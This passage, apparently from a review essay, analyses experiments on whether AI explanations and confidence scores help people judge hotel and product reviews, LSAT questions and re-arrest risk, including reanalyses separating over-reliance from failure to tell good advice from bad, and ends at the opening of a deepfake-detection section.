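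Lai and Tan called the random heatmap's effect a placebo effect, but argued that the real heatmap must have conveyed something more because it raised trust significantly further (p < 0.001). That inference is reasonable. People may have noticed that the highlighted words made sense, or at least that they weren't words like "the", and concluded that the classifier was competent. However, that would be different from using the explanation to check whether the classifier is right about the review at hand. If people agreed blindly, the additional 5.3 points of agreement would add an expected 3.9 points of accuracy, and the real heatmap's actual advantage over the random one was about 3 to 4 points. Blind agreement can therefore account for the whole advantage, without people getting better at choosing which predictions to accept. In Lai and Tan's own tests, participants agreed significantly more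 with correct predictions than with wrong ones when the highlighting was random (p = 0.015), but not when it was real.

Lai and Tan also falsely told further groups that the classifier was right 70%, 60% or 50% of the time, without changing its predictions. Even the group told 50% was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the predicted label. A sensible person told 50% should ignore the classifier, so the participants evidently did not interpret the figure as a measure of its accuracy. When Lai and Tan added that 50% means the machine is correct 5 out of 10 times, accuracy fell by about 7% and agreement with the classifier by about 10%, and the group no longer differed significantly from those who saw only the label. Almost any addition seems to have made the label more persuasive, unless it spelled out that the classifier was no better than chance.

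Whether blind agreement helps or harms depends on the AI's accuracy. If q is that accuracy, each additional point of blind agreement changes the person's accuracy by 2q − 1 points. That is 0.74 for Lai and Tan's classifier, 0.08 for an AI that is right 54% of the time, and negative for one that is wrong more often than right. A persuasive but uninformative explanation would therefore have made little difference with a mediocre AI and done harm with a bad one. The behavioural value of 0.07 measures the effect of random highlighting with this particular classifier, so the same benefit shouldn't be expected elsewhere. This also applies to most of the 0.10 from the real heatmap.

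Despite the number of participants, it is hard to establish from these data whether the real heatmap helped anyone catch the classifier's errors. The classifier was wrong on about 42 of the 320 reviews, so each condition produced only about 210 answers to misclassified reviews. From the published figures, participants accepted the wrong label in roughly 74% of those cases with the real heatmap and 67% with the random one, a difference of about one and a half standard errors in favour of the random heatmap.

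## Judging product reviews and answering law-school test questions

People can outperform an AI only by catching some of its mistakes, and Lai and Tan's classifier made few that people could catch. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either did alone. Explanations did not improve their results further once people could see how confident the AI was, and they made people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong.

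Hullman's group has rescored the experiment twice. In 2024 it rescored the law-school test questions and found that participants followed the AI too often, but lost far more by following it on the wrong questions. In 2026 it rescored the product reviews and found that almost none of the explanations contained information that participants had not already used.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

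Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, in which explanations had seemed to help. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In a study of nutrition judgements, for example, people alone scored 46%, the AI alone 75%, and people with the AI 74%.

Their own participants worked on one of three tasks. Some judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, and others did the same with Amazon book reviews. A third group answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning and have one correct answer among four options.

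In pilot studies, unaided workers got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. Bansal and colleagues then picked 50 unambiguous reviews from each collection so that the AI was right on 84% of them. They also took 20 questions from an LSAT preparation book, and the AI was right on 65% of those. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model further trained for each task. It made eight mistakes on each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT questions, so all the experiment's evidence about catching an AI's mistakes comes from 23 mistakes.

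Every participant who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence percentage. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues had used separate data to adjust the percentages to match how often the AI was right. These percentages were quite informative. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 where it was more confident, but only 18 of the 25 where it was less confident.

One group per task saw nothing else. The other groups also saw an explanation in one of these formats:

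- **Explain-Top-1** highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer.
- **Explain-Top-2** also highlighted, in a second colour, the words that counted most towards the opposite answer.
- **Adaptive** showed both sides when the AI's confidence was below its median, and only the AI's side otherwise.
- **Expert** used the adaptive format, but with phrases that one of the researchers had picked out by hand.

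LIME generated the highlighting on the reviews for the first three formats. No automated method could produce sensible explanations for the LSAT, so a researcher wrote them all. When the AI's answer was correct, the researcher condensed the preparation book's explanation to at most two sentences. When it was wrong, the researcher made up a supporting argument of similar tone and length, so participants still read a plausible case for it.

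Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 workers on Mechanical Turk and report about 100 usable participants per group. Each person worked under one condition and was told after each answer whether it was correct. The LSAT figures are not quite consistent. If only 35% of 508 workers passed the screening, about 178 were left to fill five groups of 100, so 508 is presumably the number who finished.

The pay gave participants a reason to try to beat the AI. On the reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. The AI was right 84% of the time, so copying it could not earn either bonus. The LSAT bonuses gave participants less reason to try, because copying the AI was enough for the bonus at 50% correct, and the next one required 85%, which few people could hope to reach.

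### More accurate together, with or without explanations

On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than both unaided people and the AI alone, the complementary result that researchers had failed to get in the earlier studies. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. In relative terms, they were 2.2% more accurate than unaided people on the book reviews and 20.1% more accurate on the LSAT questions.

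No explanation produced a statistically significant improvement over showing the confidence score alone. The p-values for Explain-Top-1 were 0.24 on beer reviews, 0.22 on book reviews and 0.64 on LSAT questions. For the adaptive format, they were 0.31, 0.28 and 0.87. Replacing LIME's highlighting with a researcher's made no significant difference either. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of participants who saw the researcher's highlighting rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence score.

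Explanations changed people's behaviour. When the AI was right, people who saw Explain-Top-1 did somewhat better than people who saw only its confidence. When the AI was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues describe this as an increase in blind trust. The overall change was close to zero because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. It was right on 84% of the reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those offsets a loss of 5.25 points on the rest.

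Book reviews were an exception, since Explain-Top-1 raised accuracy by 5% on those the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes and learned to discount the AI. In their sample of written comments, 30% of book participants reported mostly ignoring it, compared with 23% on beer and 11% on the LSAT. But they also write that the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors more on books than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with people having spotted them easily. It does seem clear that the AI had little to offer on books, because it got few reviews right that people found difficult.

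Matching the AI's accuracy to that of its users also meant that people could no longer gain much by simply following it, as they could on the hotel reviews. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, the AI is right in only 54% of their disagreements on beer reviews, compared with about 86% on hotel reviews. Explanations that mainly persuade people to follow the AI should therefore look helpful in Lai and Tan's experiment and useless in this one, which is roughly what happened.

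Both reanalyses also measure only accuracy, not time saved. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews reported that the highlighting helped them read faster.

### What the highlighting could add on the reviews

Guo, Ustun and Hullman rescored the beer and book reviews in 2026, using the original explanations, predictions and answers. For each behavioural value, the comparison group saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

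| Explanation | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-Top-1 | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Explain-Top-2 | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.014) |
| Adaptive | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Expert | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. A value of 0.02 is one review in 50, so even the most favourable end of any interval amounts to one extra correct answer per person. The gain from the real heatmap on the hotel reviews was 0.10. Only the interval for Explain-Top-2 on beer clearly excludes zero, and it indicates lower accuracy, though one such result in eight comparisons may not mean much. Together, the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a useful gain in accuracy on these 100 reviews, which non-significant tests alone could not do.

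Guo, Ustun and Hullman say the null result occurred because the highlighting repeated what people had already worked out. On its own, the Explain-Top-1 highlighting on books would give a rational agent about half of the theoretical value of explanation. But an agent who already had participants' answers would gain almost nothing from any of the explanations except Explain-Top-1 on books.

This makes sense given how well participants did without explanations. On beer they were right 89% of the time, so nothing could have added more than 11 points. The confidence score probably accounts for much of that performance. Consider someone who follows the AI on the 25 reviews where it is more confident and judges the other 25 alone. If people are equally accurate on both halves, this person's expected accuracy is:

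0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.89

That matches the group's actual score. People are probably less accurate on the reviews that are hard for the AI, so participants may have done a little better than this simple rule. An explanation had to improve on a confidence score that already separated the AI's reliable answers from its doubtful ones. In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, the comparison group saw only a label, with no indication of how reliable it was.

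The highlighting may have held further information despite the near-zero values, because accuracy is a coarse way to score it. An agent scored on accuracy who already has people's answers gains from an explanation only if it sometimes makes the opposite answer more likely to be right. Suppose the highlighting divided the beer reviews into two halves, with people right 98% of the time on one and 80% on the other. That would help someone choose which reviews to check again, but the agent would still repeat people's answers in both halves, so the human-complementary value would be exactly zero. The more accurate people already are, the harder it is for any explanation to raise this value.

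Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe a way around this in their appendix. Each choice between two actions has a threshold, the probability at which the better action changes. They can calculate a signal's value at every threshold between 0% and 100%. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable in every decision problem with the same two possible states. For the product reviews, they scored accuracy, which fixes the threshold at 50%. A threshold of 90% would suit a shop that wants to be nearly sure a review is positive before quoting it in an advertisement, and an explanation might have some value at that threshold.

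The exception, Explain-Top-1 on books, may also have a mundane explanation. The highlighting in this format has the colour of the AI's answer, so it reveals the AI's prediction. Explain-Top-2 uses both colours and doesn't reveal it. Book participants ignored the AI more than others did, so their answers reflected less of the information it provided. Part of the "new" information in the Explain-Top-1 highlighting could therefore be the AI's prediction, which was already on participants' screens.

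The estimates also warrant caution because each dataset has only 50 reviews, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman again tried up to 100 groups, more than the number of reviews. With so few reviews, it is hard to tell a value near zero from one slightly above it, so the contrast between Explain-Top-1 on books and the other seven cases is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Whether anyone could have predicted the null result

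Guo, Ustun and Hullman claim that their framework would have predicted, before the study was run, that explanations would not help with the reviews. This claim is important because the method's main practical use would be to help researchers avoid experiments that cannot succeed.

One advantage of the calculation is that it needs only the labelled reviews, the explanations, and answers from people who worked without the explanations. Bansal and colleagues could have had all of this before the main study, and they did run a pilot on beer reviews with 50 workers who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence.

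But Guo, Ustun and Hullman made the calculation about five years after the results came out. They already knew which outcome the method was supposed to predict when they chose how to group the texts and how much overfitting to tolerate, and they had not fixed in advance how small a value would count as a prediction of failure. The agreement between the calculation and the result is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, although none of this suggests that they adjusted anything to fit the result.

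The details don't fit the claim perfectly either. On books, the method found some complementary information for Explain-Top-1 and almost none for the adaptive format, so a researcher should have expected a benefit from Explain-Top-1. The measured effect was 0.01 for both. Differences this small are weak evidence, but the method did not identify which explanation would do better.

A larger problem is that an explanation can help people without containing new information, so a complementary value of zero does not imply a behavioural value of zero. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's own paper, for example, random highlighting on the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 0.07. A forecast based only on the information in the highlighted words would have missed that gain.

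For Explain-Top-1, Bansal and colleagues had a simpler basis for a forecast. Their pilot on beer reviews had compared both formats with confidence alone and found no significant improvement, so they correctly expected Explain-Top-1 to perform about as well as the confidence score in the main study. They also expected the adaptive format to improve performance, and higher-quality explanations to improve it further, but those predictions were wrong. The rational-agent calculation could have helped with these by giving them a reason to doubt that rearranging the highlighting, or having a person choose it, would add much to what people already knew.

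So the method probably would have given the right warning in this case. To show that its warnings are reliable, researchers would need to publish the calculation for a range of tasks, including some where it predicts success, before collecting any answers with explanations.

### Following the AI on the wrong LSAT questions

Guo and colleagues (2024) rescored only the LSAT questions, on the grounds that the original study reached the same conclusions for the reviews. They compared four groups, one of which saw no explanation beyond the AI's confidence. The other three saw Explain-Top-1, Explain-Top-2 and the adaptive format, respectively.

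The LSAT analysis used different measures from the later analysis of the reviews. The 2024 framework measures from the better-of-two baseline, which here is the AI's score, and its rational agent never receives the explanation because it would add no information. The LSAT result therefore doesn't measure how informative the explanations were, so it can't be compared with the near-zero values for beer and book reviews to determine which task had better explanations.

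All four groups beat the better-of-two baseline, which confirms Bansal and colleagues' finding of complementary performance. But they closed only a small part of the gap between that baseline and the rational benchmark. Explanations did not significantly reduce reliance loss or discrimination loss.

In the published paper, Guo and colleagues plot the LSAT scores on an axis from roughly 60% to 90% without printing the values, but other published numbers allow a rough reconstruction. The AI was right on 65% of the questions, and its score was the baseline, so unaided people must have scored no higher than that. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 20.1% more accurate than unaided people and also beat the AI, which puts unaided accuracy above 54%. The benchmark can be estimated by assuming that the agent can always tell which of the two answers is right when one of them is, and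 that people and the AI make mistakes independently.

| Quantity | Approximate range | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 54–65% | 60% |
| AI alone (the baseline) | 65% | 65% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 65–78% | 72% |
| Rational benchmark | 84–88% | 86% |

In the middle of the range, the value of information is 21 points (86 − 65), and participants captured 7 of them, or about a third. Guo and colleagues call this a small proportion, which suggests that the true figures are somewhat lower. On any of these figures, participants did much worse than an ideal judge could have with the same two answers.

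Bansal and colleagues had pointed to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agree that participants in every group relied on the AI more than the rational agent would. But an ideal agent who followed the AI as often as participants did scored almost as well as the rational agent. They conclude that over-reliance explains only a small part of the shortfall, and that nearly all of it was discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with coarsened signals.

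This result comes partly from the form of the task. On a question with four options, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong, in which case it makes no difference whom the agent follows. In the middle-of-the-range example, with wrong answers spread evenly over the options, the AI is right in 46% of disagreements, the person in 37%, and neither in 17%. An agent could follow the AI in 46% to 63% of disagreements without losing any correct answers. Participants could therefore exceed the agent's reliance level by a fair margin without getting fewer answers right.

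The pseudocode in the paper's appendix may widen this margin. It ranks all of a participant's questions, including those on which the person and the AI agree, and counts the agreed questions toward the number of times the agent must follow the AI. If the actual code does the same, over-reliance would almost never appear as a loss on this task, and the discrimination loss would be somewhat overstated, because the two losses must add up to the same total. This doesn't make over-reliance the main problem on the LSAT, but the finding that it was harmless shouldn't be generalized to tasks with two options, where either the person or the AI is right in every disagreement.

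The benchmark is also demanding because the agent in effect has the answer key. There were only 20 questions, and hundreds of participants answered each one, so holding back some of their answers for testing still leaves every question in the data the agent learns from. This is less of a distortion than it would be for hotel reviews, because the text of an LSAT question determines its answer. But it means that discrimination loss covers two different failures. Participants who followed the AI on a question it got wrong might have been able to spot the error but not bothered to check, or they might have found the question too hard.

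The reanalysis used the LSAT to represent the whole experiment, so its diagnosis may not hold for all three tasks. Bansal and colleagues found that the beer reviews and the LSAT were well suited to having people and the AI correct each other, but the book reviews were much less so. A reanalysis of the book reviews could have found far less room for improvement over the baseline.

### From lowering trust to showing where the AI is likely to be wrong

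Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that changing how much people trust the AI in general would recover very little of the lost performance on the LSAT questions. Designers could try to reduce over-reliance by stating the AI's accuracy, warning that it makes mistakes, or making its advice less prominent. But participants who followed the AI less often, without knowing better when to follow it, would reject good answers along with bad ones.

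General trust was not far off, plausibly because participants learned after every answer whether they were right, so they could form an impression of how good the AI was and how good they were. Lai and Tan's participants had only three practice reviews to form such an impression, and they relied on their classifier too little.

To reduce discrimination loss, people need information that varies by question. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should convey how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth, so that people can tell when it is likely to succeed or fail. LIME and SHAP instead describe how the AI reached its answer. Guo and colleagues also point out that people can misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own, and that these errors call for different help. Someone who overrates the AI on a particular question needs a sign of its uncertainty, while someone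 who overrates their own reasoning might gain more from learning how people usually do on such questions.

The LSAT explanations were poorly suited to helping participants detect the AI's mistakes. The researcher wrote an argument for every option in the same style, so the AI's wrong answers came with arguments as fluent as those for its right ones. Participants could detect a mistake only by finding the flaw in the argument, which is roughly the skill the LSAT tests. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, only 2% on the LSAT reported using them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 17% on the reviews.

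Every group with AI help saw the confidence score, which was the most direct sign of when the AI might be wrong. But for the LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the score so that the AI's two most probable options added up to 100%. If the AI gave those options 40% and 30%, the screen would have shown 57% confidence in the first. Before designing new explanations, researchers could easily try showing the unscaled probability, after checking it against how often the AI is right.

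Telling people when to doubt the AI may not be enough. The adaptive format was designed to do this, and people did agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. Their accuracy did not improve, because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find a better one. On the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident, it was still right 72% of the time, so doubting it helps only people who can beat 72% on those reviews. The problem is greater on the LSAT, where rejecting the AI's answer leaves three others to choose from.

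Bansal and colleagues had already reached part of this diagnosis. They called for explanations that inform people when the AI's reasoning is sound instead of merely convincing them, and noted that people who suspect a mistake also need help solving the problem. Their suggestions include having the AI argue against its own answer, present the best evidence for every option without recommending any, or withhold its recommendation until the person has answered. The 2024 reanalysis adds an estimate of how much of the loss comes from too much trust overall and how much from trust in the wrong places, which the original comparison of accuracy on right and wrong predictions could not provide.

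*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* also argues that studies of AI-assisted decisions often conflate how much people rely on the AI with how good their decisions are, and that people frequently can't judge whether a particular recommendation is correct. On the LSAT questions, that inability was the much larger source of lost performance, and neither one argument nor two measurably reduced it.

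## Predicting whether a defendant will be re-arrested

Nobody can tell for certain from a short criminal record whether police will arrest a person again, whereas a good enough reader can find the answer to an LSAT question. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) gave people such records together with an AI's risk estimate. Some participants saw the estimate at once, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. The two groups were almost equally accurate. Guo and colleagues (2024) rescored the data and concluded that answering first had improved people's reliance on the AI. That conclusion is shaky, mainly because half of the participants never gave the unaided answer that the calculation requires.

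### Forty profiles and two orders

The profiles came from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, whose data covered 117,464 people sentenced in the state's criminal courts. About 42% had a new arrest within three years. Fogliato and colleagues trained a Lasso logistic regression, a simple statistical model that drops predictors that add little, on 70% of the records and drew the survey's 3,523 profiles from the rest. This model served as the AI. With a 50% risk cutoff for predicting re-arrest, it was right about 66% of the time. Three other types of model did no better.

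Each profile was a short paragraph giving the person's race, sex, age, current charge and criminal history. The AI also used counts of past arrests for particular kinds of crime, but models trained without those counts were about as accurate.

The participants were 531 Mechanical Turk workers. About 900 others had failed an attention check. Each participant judged 40 people, rating the likelihood of re-arrest on a slider from 0% to 100% and then saying whether they thought the person had been re-arrested. For the first 14 profiles, participants had no AI and learned the outcome each time. For the next 25, they had the AI's estimate but no feedback.

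For those 25 profiles, one group of 260 people saw the AI's estimate alongside the profile. The other 271 people answered both questions first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers. Fogliato and colleagues expected the group that saw the estimate right away to *anchor* on it, meaning to stay too close to the first number they saw. A bonus of up to $5 depended on the accuracy of the yes/no answers for 12 of the profiles and the quality of the probabilities for the other 13.

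### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final yes/no answers | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Final yes/no answers that matched the AI's | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average distance between final probability and the AI's | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |

Fogliato and colleagues found no anchoring. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction ended up with probabilities closer to the AI's than the other group did. The two groups' yes/no answers agreed with the AI's at exactly the same rate, and none of the accuracy measures differed significantly.

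The AI barely improved the yes/no answers. In the answer-first group, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.6%, which was not a significant change. Answering "no" every time would have been right for the 58% of people in the profiles who had no new arrest, and participants were told the 42% re-arrest rate in the instructions. So the average participant, with both the profile and the AI, did no better than this no-information baseline. One reason is that participants predicted re-arrest in about 59% of cases, twice as often as the AI.

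Many participants also had no fixed rule for turning a probability into a yes or no. The bonus rewarded answering "yes" whenever re-arrest was more likely than not. But participants predicted re-arrest in 26% of the cases where they put its likelihood below 50%, and predicted no re-arrest in 9% of the cases where they put it above 50%. Only about a third of participants always followed the 50% rule, and most didn't apply any other consistent cut-off.

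Fogliato and colleagues suggest that some people struggled with probabilities or answered carelessly. Others may have felt that missing a re-arrest was worse than wrongly predicting one. Someone who thinks it is one and a half times as bad should answer "yes" whenever the probability of re-arrest is above 40%. A "yes" between 40% and 50% would be a mistake for a rational agent scored on accuracy, but it may reflect a different view of how bad each error is.

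### One score for both kinds of answer

Guo and colleagues put both answers on the same quadratic scale:

score = 1 − (a − s)²

Here s is 1 if the defendant was re-arrested and 0 if not, and a is the participant's answer as a number between 0 and 1. An answer of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant was not re-arrested and 0.51 if they were. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, so the average score for yes/no answers is their accuracy.

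On this scale, people scored much higher when they gave probabilities than when they gave yes/no answers. Guo and colleagues take this as support for the original finding that no fixed rule connects the two kinds of answer, but the support is weak because the scale favours probabilities whoever is answering. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.75, while the AI's own yes/no predictions score 0.66.

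The rational agent also expects a higher score when it can state a probability instead of answering yes or no. If the likelier outcome has probability p, a yes/no answer has an expected score of p, and a stated probability has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is higher by (1 − p)². An agent who knows only the base rate would expect 0.76 for stating a probability and 0.58 for a yes/no answer. This agent follows the 50% rule perfectly and still does better with probabilities, so a gap between the scores can't show that people lacked a rule. Fogliato and colleagues' direct comparison of each person's two answers can show this.

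Comparing people with and without the AI on the same kind of answer is more informative. Guo and colleagues found that participants with the AI outscored unaided people on probabilities but only matched them on yes/no answers. This fits a result in the original paper, where the answer-first group's probabilities ranked a person who had a new arrest above one who didn't 62.9% of the time, up from 60.1% (guessing gives 50%). The AI had improved people's sense of who was riskier, but most of that improvement disappeared when they had to say yes or no.

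### Equal raw scores and unequal baselines

Guo and colleagues object to comparing the two orders on raw scores because the groups had different baselines and rational benchmarks. The better-of-two baseline is the AI's own score, which was slightly higher for the group that saw the AI at once. Although the raw scores were about the same, people who answered first did better relative to their baseline and benchmark.

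The adjustment is sensible, but it doesn't reveal a hidden effect of the order. The AI's estimates were the same regardless of when people saw them, so its accuracy could differ between the two groups only because they judged different profiles. Fogliato and colleagues gave about 60% of participants sets of 25 profiles chosen so that the AI got 16 or 17 right, and gave the rest random sets. With that many random sets, chance would typically make the AI's accuracy differ between the groups by about half a percentage point. That is smaller than the standard error in the comparison of participants' own accuracy, which is nearly a full point.

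The ceiling is a bigger problem. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues used the overfitted benchmark, in which an agent who recognises a profile already knows what happened to that person. Fogliato and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what this implies for yes/no answers. Unaided participants were right 56.7% of the time, the AI was right 66.3% of the time, and they disagreed on 38.3% of cases. At least one of them was therefore right on:

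(0.567 + 0.663 + 0.383) / 2 = 81% of cases

An agent who always knew which answer to choose would score 81%, about 14 points above the AI, but no real agent could do that from these profiles. Four types of model all scored about 66%, which suggests that the records contain little more predictive information. Participants knew nothing about the defendants beyond the profiles, so their answers gave a rational agent no additional information. The highest achievable score is probably close to the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues similarly write that they would not expect participants to outperform an AI with all the same information.

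By the standard Guo and colleagues applied to the hotel reviews, this experiment is also a poor place to look for complementary performance. The losses are also hard to interpret because they are fractions of a value of information that could be 14 points or almost nothing, depending on the estimation method.

### Unaided answers from people who never gave any

Reliance loss and discrimination loss both depend on what each person would have answered alone. Only the answer-first group gave those answers, which leaves 260 participants without them. In their formal description of the task, Guo and colleagues treat the unaided answer as a random draw from the answers people give to the same profile, as they did for the hotel reviews.

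The draw assumes that the two groups would have answered alike without the AI, which is reasonable because participants were randomly assigned. It also assumes that, for a given profile, a participant's own first answer predicts their final answer no better than another participant's first answer does. This is almost certainly false, because the answer-first group changed only 10.2% of their yes/no answers after seeing the AI's estimate, and two people reading the same profile presumably disagree far more often than that.

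The difference greatly affects measured reliance. Of the changes that the answer-first group made, 68.3% were towards the AI's answer, so they switched to the AI's answer in about 18% of the cases where they first disagreed with it (0.102 × 0.683 / 0.383). If a researcher replaced their first answers with strangers' answers, many people who had agreed with the AI all along would appear to have switched to its answer. Measured reliance would rise to 65%, the overall rate of agreement with the AI, if strangers' answers were unrelated to participants' final answers. But everyone reads the same profile, so the answers would be related and measured reliance would fall between 18% and 65%.

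The split between the two losses would change with it. The table keeps participants' final accuracy at 57.6% and uses the optimistic ceiling of 81%:

| Measured reliance in disagreements | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, from people's own first answers | 17 points | 6 points |
| 50%, if strangers' answers raised it that far | 5 points | 18 points |

When the analysis uses participants' own first answers, their main problem is that they follow the AI too rarely. The same final decisions could look like a failure to tell good advice from bad if the analysis used other people's answers instead. The percentages for the hotel reviews and the LSAT questions have the same weakness, because those participants didn't give unaided answers either.

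The draws are also based on few answers. The 271 people who answered first gave 6,775 first answers to about 3,500 profiles, or roughly two per profile. Adding everyone's answers from the 14 practice cases would raise the average to about four.

In the published paper, Guo and colleagues assume that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's. In a later version, they assume only that people have an "inner model" that would let them make one. This also covers people who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but their own predictions are still missing. A researcher could use the existing data to test how much it matters to substitute strangers' predictions, by calculating the answer-first group's losses once with their own first predictions and once with strangers'.

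Asking everyone to answer first would not solve the problem, because answering first is the treatment in this experiment. Anyone who has given an unaided answer can no longer represent people who see the AI immediately.

### Does the reanalysis contradict the original?

Guo and colleagues report that, for both kinds of answer, reliance loss was lower and discrimination loss slightly higher when people answered first. They suggest that answering first helps people rely on the AI to the right degree but doesn't help them tell when it is likely to be correct. They say the reliance result contradicts Fogliato and colleagues' conclusion.

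The reanalysis of the probabilities contradicts little in the original study. Fogliato and colleagues had already reported that people who answered first ended up closer to the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, this would be consistent with less under-reliance. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that people didn't anchor and that accuracy didn't differ. The reanalysis overturns neither conclusion, and Guo and colleagues also describe the raw scores as similar.

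Their measure also works poorly for probability estimates, because it counts a person as relying on the AI only if the final answer equals the AI's. In the answer-first group, people moved on average 37% of the way towards the AI's estimate. About 6% of them always adopted its number, and 11% always took the average of their number and the AI's.

Averaging the person's and the AI's predictions can even beat the framework's agent, which must choose one of the two. If the person predicts 60%, the AI predicts 40% and the true probability is 50%, each prediction has an expected score of 0.74, but their average has an expected score of 0.75. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two recommendations may not suit answers on a continuous scale.

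The yes/no result is harder to reconcile with the original study, where both groups agreed with the AI on 65.4% of cases. If Guo and colleagues drew unaided answers for everyone, the two groups' average reliance should have been nearly the same. The difference in reliance loss would then have to come from the different profiles, variation in reliance between participants, or chance. If they used real first answers for one group and drawn answers for the other, the two losses aren't comparable. The drawn answers should also have made the group that saw the AI's prediction immediately look less under-reliant, but they report the opposite.

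Participants saw a percentage from the AI rather than a yes/no recommendation, so the reanalysis has to convert it into a yes or no, presumably at 50%. But when participants themselves put the likelihood between 40% and 49%, they predicted re-arrest 44% of the time. Someone who saw an AI estimate of 45% and answered "yes" may have thought they were following the AI's advice.

This may explain an odd pattern in the answer-first group. Participants switched in 49.8% of cases when the AI's estimate implied a re-arrest they had not predicted, but in only 14.8% when it implied no re-arrest and they had predicted one. In nearly a third of all changes, participants who had agreed with the AI switched to an answer that neither they nor the AI had recommended, a case the framework does not cover.

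The check with grouped signals should help here because it doesn't let the agent memorise outcomes, but the paper describes its result inconsistently. The summary in the appendix seems to say that seeing the AI's output immediately lowered reliance loss, which is the opposite of the main result. But the note on the appendix's figure matches the main result, that people who answered before seeing the AI's output had less reliance loss, and the appendix begins with the statement that all the conclusions held.

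The summary most likely swaps the two groups or uses "improve" to mean "increase". The note on the figure doesn't settle the question, because it repeats the main figure's note word for word and may have been copied. The sentence would also fit the results if the calculation had used real first answers for one group and drawn answers for the other. The later version of the paper leaves the sentence unchanged.

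The evidence supports a modest effect of answering first, which brought people's probabilities about three points closer to the AI's with no detectable gain in accuracy. Participants who answered first also took longer, averaging 14.9 minutes on the 40 profiles instead of 11.4. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that these participants felt freer to accept the AI's estimate because they had already shown some independence, while those who saw it at once may have wanted to avoid looking as if they had copied it. An earlier experiment they discuss found better predictions when people answered first, so the effect may depend on the task.

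Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reused the yes/no answers of the answer-first group as one of ten datasets, most of them from other tasks. Across the ten, when the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people take too little advice and are poor at telling good advice from bad.

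They propose using the person's first answer differently. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten datasets, this did better than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Where people with advice had done worse than the AI alone, as they did here, the method narrowed the gap.

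### A risk score rather than an explanation

This experiment provides evidence about how people use a risk score and when to show it to them, whereas the hotel-review and LSAT experiments tested explanations. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, the estimated likelihood of re-arrest, but no reasons for the estimate. Both groups saw the same estimates. The experiment therefore can't show whether feature explanations such as LIME or SHAP help people.

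Even for risk scores, the rational benchmark concerns predictions rather than sentencing decisions. Fogliato and colleagues compared participants' answers with what judges had decided. Among people charged with drug offences, judges had imprisoned 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the re-arrest rates were nearly the same (47% and 45%). Judges also weigh how serious the crime was, which a score based only on predicting re-arrest leaves out. A judge could therefore fall well short of the benchmark while following the sentencing guidelines exactly.

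## Detecting deepfake videos

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021), Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a short video was real or a *deepfake*, meaning a video that a neural network has altered, for example by swapping one person's face for another's. All participants gave their own answer before seeing an AI's estimate, and could then revise it. In the re-arrest experiment, half of the participants never gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so the reanalysis had to invent one for them. People and the AI were about equally accurate at detecting deepfakes but made different mistakes. Hullman's group has since rescored the data in two papers. On their measure, the AI's predictions carried about four times as much information as one person's unaided answer, and people who saw the predictions used only part of that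 information.

### One video, two answers

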